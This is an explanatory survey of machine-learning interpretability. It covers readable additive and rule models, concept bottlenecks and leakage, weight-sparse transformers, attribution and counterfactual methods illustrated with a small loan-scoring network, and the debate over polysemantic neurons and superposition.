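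Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model with ten two-variable terms on one of the study's datasets, which covers 14,199 patients. The asthma effect appeared again, now as a plot that a doctor could delete or redraw. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk, probably for similar reasons, and nobody had noticed this in the 1990s. The readable model was also slightly more accurate than the others they compared. It practically tied with boosted trees, which add together many small trees, on the much larger task of predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

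| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest (many trees combined) | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with two-variable terms | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The readmission model has more than 4,000 terms, too many for anyone to read. Caruana and colleagues instead sorted the terms for each patient by how much each added to the predicted risk. The list is exact because the model makes its prediction by adding up those same numbers, but it explains only the prediction for that patient, not the whole model.

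In a later talk, Caruana (2022) called the unrepaired pneumonia model correct for actuarial use. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die given the care they normally get, and asthmatics do die less often. The same curve is dangerous when a hospital is deciding whom to treat. The plot shows what the model has learned, but someone who knows medicine and the model's purpose has to decide whether it is a mistake. Repairs can also be incomplete. Caruana and colleagues warn that the curves change when developers add or remove a correlated input variable and retrain. If developers dropped asthma from the data, some of its effect might move to wheezing.

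### Rudin's argument

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should use readable models instead of trying to explain opaque ones. If an explanation matched an opaque model everywhere, it would be a readable copy, and nobody would need the original. Every post hoc explanation of a truly opaque model must therefore be wrong somewhere. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, a defendant cannot tell whether their case falls in the other 10%.

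An explanation that predicts a model's outputs well may still describe the wrong computation. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica studied COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. They fitted a linear model that included race and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race, except through the correlation of race with age and criminal history in the data.

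Her main example compares COMPAS with three rules. COMPAS takes in more than 130 items of information. The rules, which a program called CORELS learned from data on Broward County, Florida, predict an arrest within two years for males aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. They predict no arrest for everyone else. The error rates of the two are similar. CORELS finds its rules by minimising

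share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules

With λ at 0.01, each extra rule has to lower the error rate by at least one percentage point. A defendant can read the whole list and object to it, for instance because it predicts an arrest for every 18-year-old man, including those with no record.

This example is weaker evidence about complexity than it seems, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and Rudin herself thinks it would be readable if the company published it. The comparison shows that keeping the model secret did not make it more accurate. Her evidence from credit scoring is more relevant. In 2018 the company FICO ran a contest in which entrants had to build a black box to predict loan defaults and then explain it. One team built an additive model instead and won a prize, and Rudin reports no difference in performance between the readable models and the black boxes.

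She suspects that such cases are common. Limited data rarely determines a single best model, and if the set of almost equally accurate models, which she calls the Rashomon set, is large and varied, some of them are probably simple. Researchers have since written software that lists the near-optimal small trees for a dataset, so a lender could choose the fairest. The argument shows only that a simple model is likely to exist. Rudin acknowledges that finding it can take far more computation and expertise than training an opaque one.

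She claims equal accuracy mainly for data whose input variables already mean something, such as age or debt. A photograph's input variables are pixels, and a short rule about a handful of pixels would be useless.

### Prototypes and named concepts

For images, Rudin recommends restricting how the network reaches its conclusion. Her example is the prototype network, which stores patches of training images that are typical of each class, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. Given a new photograph, it measures how closely parts of the bird resemble each stored patch, then scores each species by a weighted sum of these similarities. The reader can inspect the patches, the matching regions and the weights, all of which the network uses to compute its scores. Rudin reports that prototype networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were built from, though harder to train.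 The similarity measure remains opaque, so a reader can see that two patches matched but not whether colour, shape or background made them match.

A concept bottleneck model passes everything through a list of concepts that people have named:

image → concepts ("black wings", "medium-sized") → species

The second step, from concepts to prediction, is often a plain weighted sum. Users can read the concept values, correct any that are wrong and see how the prediction changes. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist who tells the model that an X-ray shows bone spurs. The first step, from pixels to concepts, is no more readable than any other deep network.

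The restriction adds labour, because people normally have to label the concepts in every training image. It also reduces accuracy whenever the list of concepts leaves out something important. For example, a model with no concept for scales will have trouble recognising reptiles. Developers can have other AI models supply the concepts, but Espinosa Zarlenga notes that the resulting models still tend to perform worse than opaque networks.

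A stricter version passes on only a yes or no for each concept, where the standard one passes on a probability. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) compares the two. On bird photographs, the standard model named the right species 67.5% of the time and the stricter one 67.3%, a difference well within random variation. On CIFAR-100, which contains small pictures in 100 categories, their accuracies were 39.3% and 38.0%. Park's own model also passes on only yes or no, but it learns which concepts tend to occur together, so a user who corrects one also changes the probabilities of the others. It reached about 72% on the birds and 40% on CIFAR-100. Park's main comparison doesn't include an unrestricted network, so it shows how yes-or-no values affect accuracy but not how much accuracy is lost by using a bottleneck at all.

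### Leakage

When a concept's value is a probability, it can carry information beyond the concept it is named for, which researchers call leakage. For example, a lender's network might read bank statements and pass a value between 0 and 1 for "stable job" to its final step. A loan officer would read both 0.81 and 0.83 as "probably yes". But because training favours anything that lowers the training loss, the network might learn to give 0.83 to people with stable jobs who have missed a payment and 0.81 to those who haven't. The final step could then penalise missed payments while the loan officer sees only a score for "stable job".

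*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) illustrates leakage with a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in its value for "young", because the team name helps it classify a person as male. Leakage does not lower accuracy, so it is easy to miss. According to *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), one sign of leakage is that a model predicts better from its own concept values than the best possible predictor could from the true ones.

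Formally, a concept leaks information about the task when

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where C is the true concept, Ĉ is the model's value for it and Y is the label. I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports the average excess for several designs. It was 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck and 0.108 for a probabilistic version. An energy-based version scored only 0.002, but for a bad reason: it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts. A low leakage score is therefore no proof that the concepts explain the prediction.

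Espinosa Zarlenga thinks researchers should stop trying to eliminate leakage. Real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, and in tests on bird photographs, the designs that limited leakage lost the most accuracy as the list got shorter. Some leakage is benign on this view, as long as developers also train the model to predict well when a user has supplied all the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga answers the objection that users can no longer reconstruct the model's reasoning by saying that with an incomplete list they never could. This is not quite right, because when a model passes on only yes or no, anyone with the list and the final weights can recompute the prediction, however poor it is. A refused loan applicant would therefore have reason to prefer such a model, even though a leaky one may well be better at classifying birds.

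### Transformers with most weights at zero

To make language models easier to interpret, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) restricted the connections inside them. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero at each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron therefore had few input and output connections, which made the network less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

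The researchers next looked for the circuit behind each of 20 simple tasks, meaning the smallest set of parts that could still do the task with everything else frozen at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same loss. In one task, the model must close a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 parts and 9 connections. One part detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first part to find the opening mark, then copies the second part's value to the end of the text, where that value selects the matching mark.

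Another circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and cause an error. It did, and long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability, so studying the readable model had helped them find a weakness in ordinary ones.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues also could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, thousands of times fewer than GPT-3 has. They expect that sparse models will probably never match the most capable models. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, describes both limits as still in place.

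The circuits may also misrepresent how the full model works. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, mostly reproduced the finding that they are smaller, then tried the same search on a nonsense task, in which the model had to write "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search still found a circuit of about 30 parts that was right more than 95% of the time, compared with about 10 parts for a genuine pronoun task. It seems that removing enough parts can create an ability that the full model never used. Drori blames the search, not the sparse training. Drori also switched off the unused parts completely, whereas Gao and colleagues had held them at their averages, and this may have made the problem worse.

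In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied individual weights instead of searching for circuits. They deleted one weight at a time, had a language model write a rule for when that weight matters, and tested the rule on new text. They found reliable rules for 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary ones. This is a large improvement, but most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still lack a reliable rule.

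Another restriction, which may take less compute, is to limit how many neurons can be active at once. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories, allowing only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer to be active for any token. They had a language model describe each neuron and then use the description to predict when it would be active. The predictions were right 87% of the time, against 61% for an ordinary model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. Typically, 12 neurons were enough to reproduce one of the trained model's own predictions. They estimate that cutting the active neurons from 64 to 8 while keeping the loss the same requires a layer only about 2.3 times as wide. They have shown this only for a very small model that writes very simple stories.

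Rudin proposed banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. The rule would not rule out general-purpose chatbots, because no readable model comes close to their abilities. It could still apply to a lender that asked a chatbot to score applicants on their income and debt, since a readable model with one curve for income and another for debt might score them just as well.

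## Explaining one output by its inputs: attributions and counterfactuals

Many organisations already use models that nobody can understand directly, but they still have to explain individual decisions, such as why an applicant was refused. One common type of explanation is an attribution, which gives each input variable a number for its share in the output. Another is a counterfactual explanation, which states a small change to the input that would have changed the output. The usual methods only require running the model or calculating its gradients, so they work on networks far too large to understand directly.

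The applicant with an income of 3 and a debt of 1 (30,000 and 10,000) scored 2, and the lender requires 2.5. An attribution also needs a baseline, an input to compare the applicant with. With a baseline of zero for both variables, the calculations need these four scores:

| Income | Debt | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Because of ReLU, the score for someone with a debt and no income is 0 rather than −1, which is enough to make the methods give different results.

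### LIME: a weighted sum fitted around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". The program makes altered copies of the input by switching off random parts of it, such as words in a message or patches of a photograph. It runs the model on each copy, gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, and fits a weighted sum to the results. Formally, it looks for the simple model g that minimises

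sum over copies z of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here f is the original model, π(z) is larger for copies closer to the original input, and Ω(g) penalizes the complexity of g, for example by capping the number of words.

The loan applicant has only four possible copies. Suppose that each switched-off variable halves a copy's weight. The best fit is then

g = 0.44 + 2.33 (if income is present) − 0.67 (if debt is present)

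so the attributions are +2.33 for income and −0.67 for debt. With both present, g comes to 2.11, so the fit is slightly wrong even for the applicant it is meant to explain. A different π would give different numbers. Another version of LIME nudges each value slightly up and down instead of switching it off. Near this applicant the network computes exactly income minus debt, so that version would report slopes of +1 and −1.

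LIME can expose faults that don't show up in accuracy figures. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and was right on 94% of held-out examples. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, so the classifier had learned a quirk of the collection. They also point out that switching off parts of the input cannot explain every prediction, because if a model calls a photograph "retro" for its sepia tint, no single patch is responsible.

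### Shapley values: averaging over every order

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, objected that LIME's weights were chosen heuristically. Their method, SHAP, uses Shapley values, which come from a 1953 game theory paper on dividing a group's winnings among its players. SHAP treats the input variables as the players and the model's output as the winnings. A variable's Shapley value is the change in the output when that variable is added, averaged over every order in which the variables could be added.

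If the applicant's income is added first, the score rises from 0 to 3, and adding the debt then lowers it to 2. If the debt is added first, the score stays at 0, and adding the income then raises it to 2. The Shapley value of each input is its average contribution over the two orders, which is (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5 for income and (−1 + 0)/2 = −0.5 for debt.

The general formula is

φ_i = sum over S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

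where n is the number of input variables, S runs over every set of variables that leaves out variable i, and v(S) is the output when only the variables in S are present. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orders in which exactly the variables in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties. The attributions add up exactly to the output, counting from the baseline. A missing variable gets zero. And if the model changes so that a variable contributes at least as much as before, whichever other variables are present, its attribution does not fall. They also showed that LIME's procedure produces Shapley values with the right weights, which are infinite for the copies with everything present and everything absent. For the loan applicant, the fit must therefore match the scores of 2 with both variables present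 and 0 with both absent, so the two attributions must add up to 2. Matching the score with income alone would give income 3, matching the score with debt alone would give it 2, and the best compromise is 2.5.

Exact Shapley values take much more computation as variables are added, because the number of sets doubles with each one. Thirty variables produce more than a billion sets, so the software uses a sample of them.

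### Integrated gradients: adding up slopes along a path

For a neural network, it is cheaper to calculate the gradient, the slope of the output with respect to each input variable. But a slope can be zero at the very point one wants to explain. Suppose a score rises with savings up to 10,000 and is flat after that. An applicant with 20,000 would get a gradient of zero for savings, although savings had earned them every point. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, used a function of this shape to argue against plain gradients. Their alternative, integrated gradients, averages the slope along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x:

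IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫ from 0 to 1 of ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

In practice, 20 to 300 steps along the line are usually enough. Sundararajan and colleagues used this method to find that a question-classifying model treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question.

On the line from (0, 0) to (3, 1), income is always three times debt and debt never exceeds 2, so the slope is +1 for income and −1 for debt throughout. Multiplying each slope by the change in its input gives +3 for income and −1 for debt.

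These also add up to 2. The two methods disagree because they remove the inputs in different ways. Integrated gradients shrinks income and debt together, and along that path each unit of debt lowers the score by one point. The Shapley calculation also includes the case of debt with no income, where the debt has no effect because the score is already zero. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a similar conflict for the function min(x1, x2) and concede that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective".

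Axioms have not settled which attribution method to use. Researchers found counterexamples to the original claim that integrated gradients are the only method with certain desirable properties. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) repaired the claim with four sets of axioms, each of which singles out integrated gradients within a class of methods. Shapley values are likewise the only solution to their own axioms, so someone still has to decide which axioms suit the question.

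### What "absent" means

Few loan applicants have an income of zero, so comparing an applicant with (0, 0) is odd. The lender could instead compare the applicant with an approved customer who has an income of 5, a debt of 2 and a score of 3.

| Method | Baseline (income, debt) | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, with the weights above | (0, 0) | +2.33 | −0.67 |
| Shapley values | (0, 0) | +2.5 | −0.5 |
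| Integrated gradients | (0, 0) | +3 | −1 |
| Shapley values | (5, 2) | −2 | +1 |
| Integrated gradients | (5, 2) | −2 | +1 |

Both signs have flipped. The applicant's income now counts against them and their debt counts in their favour, because both are lower than the customer's. The two methods agree here because the network is a weighted sum throughout the region between the two people.

*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) warns that an all-zeros baseline can give strange results because the meaning of zero may be arbitrary. For a model that uses height, this baseline would compare everyone with a person zero centimetres tall. The usual alternative is to fill in absent variables with values from many real records and average the results. The records can come from anybody (the marginal version) or only from people who match the applicant on the variables that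 are present (the conditional version).

Both versions have a drawback when input variables are correlated. Suppose again that everyone in the lender's records pays a fifth of their income in tax, and that the model uses income alone. The marginal version would run the model on impossible people, such as one who earns 60,000 and pays 2,000 in tax. The conditional version avoids such people, but it gives tax half the credit for the score because knowing someone's tax is as good as knowing their income. The model never uses tax. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP conditionally, but their main estimation method assumes that the variables are independent, so it computes the marginal version.

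Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) showed in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* that, for some classifiers, Shapley values rank provably irrelevant variables above relevant ones.

### Changes that would have reversed the decision

Attributions divide an applicant's score among the inputs, but the applicant may care more about what score they needed. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed telling people what would have had to be different for them to get the decision they wanted. This could help someone understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time. Wachter and her colleagues also had European data protection law in mind.

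The applicant would have scored 2.5 and received the loan with an income of 3.5 and the same debt of 1, or with a debt of 0.5 and their actual income. "Your income was 5,000 too low" and "your debt was 5,000 too high" are therefore both correct explanations of the refusal, as is any combination of the two changes totalling 5,000, such as earning 2,000 more and owing 3,000 less.

To choose among them, researchers usually look for the x′ that minimises

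cost(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≥ 2.5 and x′ in A

where A is the set of changes the person could make. The cost can be as simple as a distance, but even then the choice of distance matters. If one adds up the changes, every option above costs the same 5,000. If one measures in a straight line, the cheapest option is to earn 2,500 more and owe 2,500 less, which nobody would have thought of as the natural explanation.

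The set A rules out advice that nobody could follow. For example, *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) excludes changes to race and gender. *Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) notes that the nearest counterfactual shows where people need to end up, but not how to get there. Suppose the applicant borrows 5,000 for a course that raises their income by 5,000. They have followed the first explanation, but their debt is now 1.5, their score is still 2, and the lender refuses them again.

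How difficult a change is also differs between people, and the lender rarely knows their circumstances. Someone with savings can pay off 5,000 of debt right away, while someone expecting a promotion can wait for their income to rise. *Low-Cost Algorithmic Recourse for Users With Uncertain Cost Functions* (2021) proposes offering several counterfactuals, chosen so that at least one is likely to be easy whatever the person's circumstances. The easiest change also leaves no margin, since an applicant who needs an income of 35,000 and reaches 34,900 is still refused. *Probabilistically Robust Recourse* (2022) treats this as a trade-off between the difficulty of a change and the risk that it will fail.

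### The disagreement problem

Two attribution methods can differ on a network with two neurons, and they differ much more on real networks. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and 21 said they had often seen explanations of the same prediction conflict. One interviewee recalled a loan refusal where one method scored a bankruptcy as contributing to the refusal and another scored it as weighing against the refusal.

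They then compared six methods on four datasets. For a network trained on records of criminal defendants, with only seven input variables, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the variables in negatively correlated orders for multiple defendants. With news articles, where every word is an input variable, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top words in the same position. With photographs, LIME and SHAP ranked regions almost identically, with a correlation of 0.90, but integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, ranked single pixels with a correlation of 0.001.

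Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 people conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. The most common reasons were that one method had better theory behind it or was newer (33%) and that one explanation matched intuition better (32%). Choosing by intuition is worrying because it discards the explanations that could reveal a fault. Finding "Posting" in the newsgroup classifier, for example, was useful because nobody would have expected it.

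Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, reply that most of the disagreement comes from comparing different quantities. In one simulation, a network learned to predict a sum in which one variable had a coefficient of 1 and an average value of 2. The variable's gradient was about 1 for every input. On average, its contribution was about 2 relative to zero and about 0 relative to the average input. All three numbers are correct. The same thing happens in the loan network, where income and debt are equally important according to the gradient (+1 and −1), but income is three times as important according to integrated gradients (+3 and −1). Krishna and colleagues' results fit this account fairly well. The gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed with the gradient multiplied by the input,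 but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, take the same view. They consider it correct for an attribution to depend on the baseline, and object only when researchers leave the baseline unstated or present the result as the only possible one. They propose a ten-item reporting checklist. This works well for researchers but helps less for an applicant who gets a letter listing "main reasons", because the lender chose the baseline and the applicant may never learn that there was one.

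*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes a more practical response, training the model so that the methods agree more. This would spare users some confusion, but methods can agree without explaining what the user wants to know.

### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a positive attribution for income can be worthless as evidence that more income would raise the score, although people often interpret it that way.

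An example with one input variable shows why. Suppose two lenders score people on income alone, and both give 0 for no income and 2 for an income of 3. One lender's score rises steadily with income. The other runs a scheme for low earners, so its score rises to 3 at an income of 2 and then falls. With no income as the baseline, any method whose attributions add up to the change in score must give income +2 at both lenders. But a small raise would help an applicant with an income of 3 at the first lender and hurt them at the second.

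The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Complete means that the attributions add up to the output minus the average output over the baseline. Linear means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input variable, then each variable's attribution depends only on its own function. The proof needs two further assumptions:

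- The input variable can take a continuous range of values around the case in question, and the baseline includes some values outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to include models that behave in any of the ways under consideration inside that neighbourhood and are made of straight pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size qualify.

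Now take any two ways the model might behave near the applicant, such as rising or falling with income, and any rule for guessing between them from the attribution alone. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Specificity is the rule's lowest chance of being right across all models that behave in the first way, and sensitivity is the same for the second. No rule can guarantee a better trade-off than tossing a coin, which scores 0.5 on both without using the model. The proof generalises the example of the two lenders. We can keep the model's behaviour near the applicant fixed and change it farther from the applicant until the attribution takes any value we choose.

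This rules out a common use of attributions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. That conclusion does not follow without further knowledge of the model.

Bilodeau and colleagues showed that attributions can fail even on models that weren't constructed as worst cases. For a simple family of curves (ax^n − x, with a drawn at random), they proved that the attribution has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. They also trained networks on eight standard datasets and tried to tell from attributions whether increasing an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but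 were also close to guessing on images.

Despite the theorem, most methods are correct for a linear model, and the plain gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes. Attributions also still describe how an output differs from the baseline's, which is all they are defined to do. Anyone who can run the model can answer the question directly by changing the inputs. For the loan applicant, this takes only one run, at an income of 3.5. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that for ten inputs and a model with a known limit on its steepness, about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of cases where a 5% change in the inputs moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms.

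*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a related result for correlated inputs, with the proof checked by computer in the language Lean. Suppose training could equally well produce a model that relies on income or one that relies on tax. A ranking that is true to each model puts income first for one and tax first for the other, so it can change when the lender retrains. The only way to keep the ranking both true to the model and stable is to stop ranking income and tax against each other.

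### Explanations that favour the provider

The example so far assumes an honest lender, but researchers have shown that a provider can disguise a biased model so that LIME and SHAP attribute its decisions to harmless input variables while the decisions still discriminate. If the provider had a motive to produce it, an attribution that gives race no weight is therefore poor evidence that the model ignores race.

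A provider may not even need to tamper with anything. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that a decision can be explained in so many ways that a provider whose interests conflict with the applicant's can pick explanations that are impossible to contest. In the loan network, for example, the lender could truthfully report that debt lowered the score or that it raised it, and could truthfully blame the refusal on income or on debt. Access to the model protects people better than an explanation chosen by the provider, because it lets an auditor compare decisions for similar people directly.

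### Attribution for language models

A chatbot's input variables are tokens, often thousands of them, and its output is a whole text. *ContextCite* (2024) set up the problem in a way that suits the older methods. The quantity to explain is the probability that the model writes this particular response,

P(response) = product over its tokens of P(token, given everything before it)

and the attributions go to parts of the documents supplied with the question.

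Much of the work since then adapts the same few ideas. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) tests its own methods on six language models and compares them with masking one token at a time, multiplying gradients by inputs, and fitting a surrogate model as LIME does. Computing gradients requires access to the weights, so outsiders can use them only on open models. The largest model tested in *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) has 32 billion weights, far fewer than GPT-3.

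Attribution is harder for generated text because each token the model writes becomes an input for the next. If a model writes an intermediate result and then uses it to answer, an attribution for the answer may point to that result and miss the part of the prompt it came from. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces influence back through the generated tokens to the prompt. On two sets of questions, with two open models of about 8 billion weights, this method beat direct attribution in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average. On mathematics problems, the average gain was 16%.

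How much these gains mean depends on the tests used to measure them, which mostly remove the tokens that an attribution ranks highest and measure how much the output changes. Other tests, such as randomising the model's weights to see whether the explanation changes, come from earlier work on images. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) found that a method can score better because it gives higher numbers overall, which makes the test remove less of the text. It proposes comparing methods with equal amounts of text left in. Models can also write plausible text from memory, as *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) notes, so deleting the sentence that gives Barack Obama's birthplace may change nothing, even if the model uses that sentence when it is present.

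Representing a missing input is a problem here too. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* removes a token by replacing its embedding with zeros, but Sundararajan and colleagues had already noted that an all-zero vector does not correspond to any valid text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) addresses this during training. It defines an attribution as faithful only if it correctly predicts the effect of altering the input and the model has been trained to handle that kind of alteration, for instance on masked text. If a model was trained only on intact text, an attribution tested by masking would not count as faithful, even if it predicted the result correctly. Other researchers are training models to report which pieces of supplied information they relied on, as in *Did the Model Use That?* (2026), and checking the reports against what influenced the answer.

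## Reading single neurons, and the dispute over superposition

Attributions and counterfactuals connect a model's output to its input but don't explain the calculation in between. To understand that calculation, researchers often start with a single neuron and ask what makes it fire (that is, have an activation far from zero).

### How researchers describe a neuron

To interpret a single neuron, researchers run the model on a large collection of texts or images, record the neuron's activation on each, and look at the inputs that activate it most. They guess what those inputs have in common and write a description, such as "mentions of Colorado". They then test whether the description lets them predict how strongly the neuron will fire on new inputs, and whether it helps them predict how the model's output will change if they switch the neuron off.

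The tests are necessary because the top inputs can mislead. Suppose the lender's customers with the largest debts also have large incomes, because banks lend more to people who earn more. These customers activate the loan network's second neuron most, so both "high earners" and "debt above 20,000" fit the top inputs. Only the second description correctly predicts that the neuron won't fire for someone who earns 100,000 and owes nothing. It also correctly predicts whose score will change if someone switches the neuron off.

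Large models have too many neurons for people to describe by hand. In a 2023 project at OpenAI, GPT-4 wrote short descriptions of the neurons in GPT-2, a much smaller model. GPT-4 then used each description to predict the neuron's activation on every token of a text, and the researchers compared the predictions with the real activations. Most descriptions predicted the activations poorly. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, the descriptions captured more than half of the variance in activation for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, or 1.7%.

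*autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* applied OpenAI's procedure to directions that a second program had learned in a layer's activations, and these directions scored better than single neurons. *NeuronScope* (2026) tries to improve the descriptions. It assumes that one neuron may respond to several distinct patterns, so it describes each pattern separately and revises the descriptions when they predict the activations poorly. On three open language models, its descriptions matched the activations better than descriptions written in one pass.

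### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A neuron that responds to several apparently unrelated things is polysemantic. The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. If most neurons were like this, researchers could list what makes each one fire but could not tell from its activation which of those things the network had detected.

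The leading explanation has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, developed it with very small ReLU networks. The simplest case has three features, A, B and C, and only two neurons. Each feature gets a direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the other two:

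A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The network stores the active features by adding up their directions, and the two neurons hold the resulting pair of numbers. To read a feature back, it multiplies each number in the pair by the matching entry in that feature's direction and adds the products. ReLU then sets any negative result to zero.

| Active features | Readings for A, B and C | After ReLU |
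|---|---|---|
| A | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| A, B and C | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

The network reconstructs a single active feature perfectly, because the interference with the other two is negative and ReLU removes it. When two features are active, it reconstructs both at half strength. When all three are active, they cancel out and the network recovers none of them.

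The scheme therefore works as long as the features are rarely active together. If each is active on one input in a hundred, independently of the others, only about 1% of the inputs with any active feature have more than one. If each is active on half of the inputs, the figure is 57%. Spaces with thousands of dimensions have room for a huge number of almost perpendicular directions, so any two features can interfere with each other much less than in the plane.

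Both neurons in this example are polysemantic, since the first responds to all three features and the second to B and C. Features are best suited to overlap when they seldom occur together, as with cat faces and car fronts, whether or not they have anything in common. If networks overlap features this way, researchers can learn little about how a network works from a neuron's mixture of inputs. They have to separate the features first, usually by training a second network called a sparse autoencoder.

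However, polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. A network with two features and two neurons could give each feature its own neuron, but it might instead store one feature as (1, 1) and the other as (1, −1). Both neurons would then respond to both features. A neuron might also respond to two things because they share something that people have overlooked.

### Cammarata's reinterpretation

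In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that the field had misread its main evidence for superposition, which he had helped produce. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature among unrelated neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit of the same kind.

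He also has a new explanation for the neuron that responds to cats and cars. As *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarises it, the neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share.

Researchers could still interpret almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer. Cammarata attributes this to the network's architecture and the weak tools of the time. He retrained the network with later improvements to the architecture, keeping the size and training data the same, and found 99–100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition were the cause, a smaller network should squeeze more unrelated things into each neuron. Cammarata found instead that neurons in smaller networks covered broader concepts. For example, one neuron responded to cars in general,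 where a larger network had neurons for particular kinds. This is his best evidence because it tests the two explanations against each other, although he himself judged which mixtures counted as a broad concept.

Cammarata thinks most of the remaining mixtures come from what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron acquires related uses as training goes on. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually also "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might well call it polysemantic.

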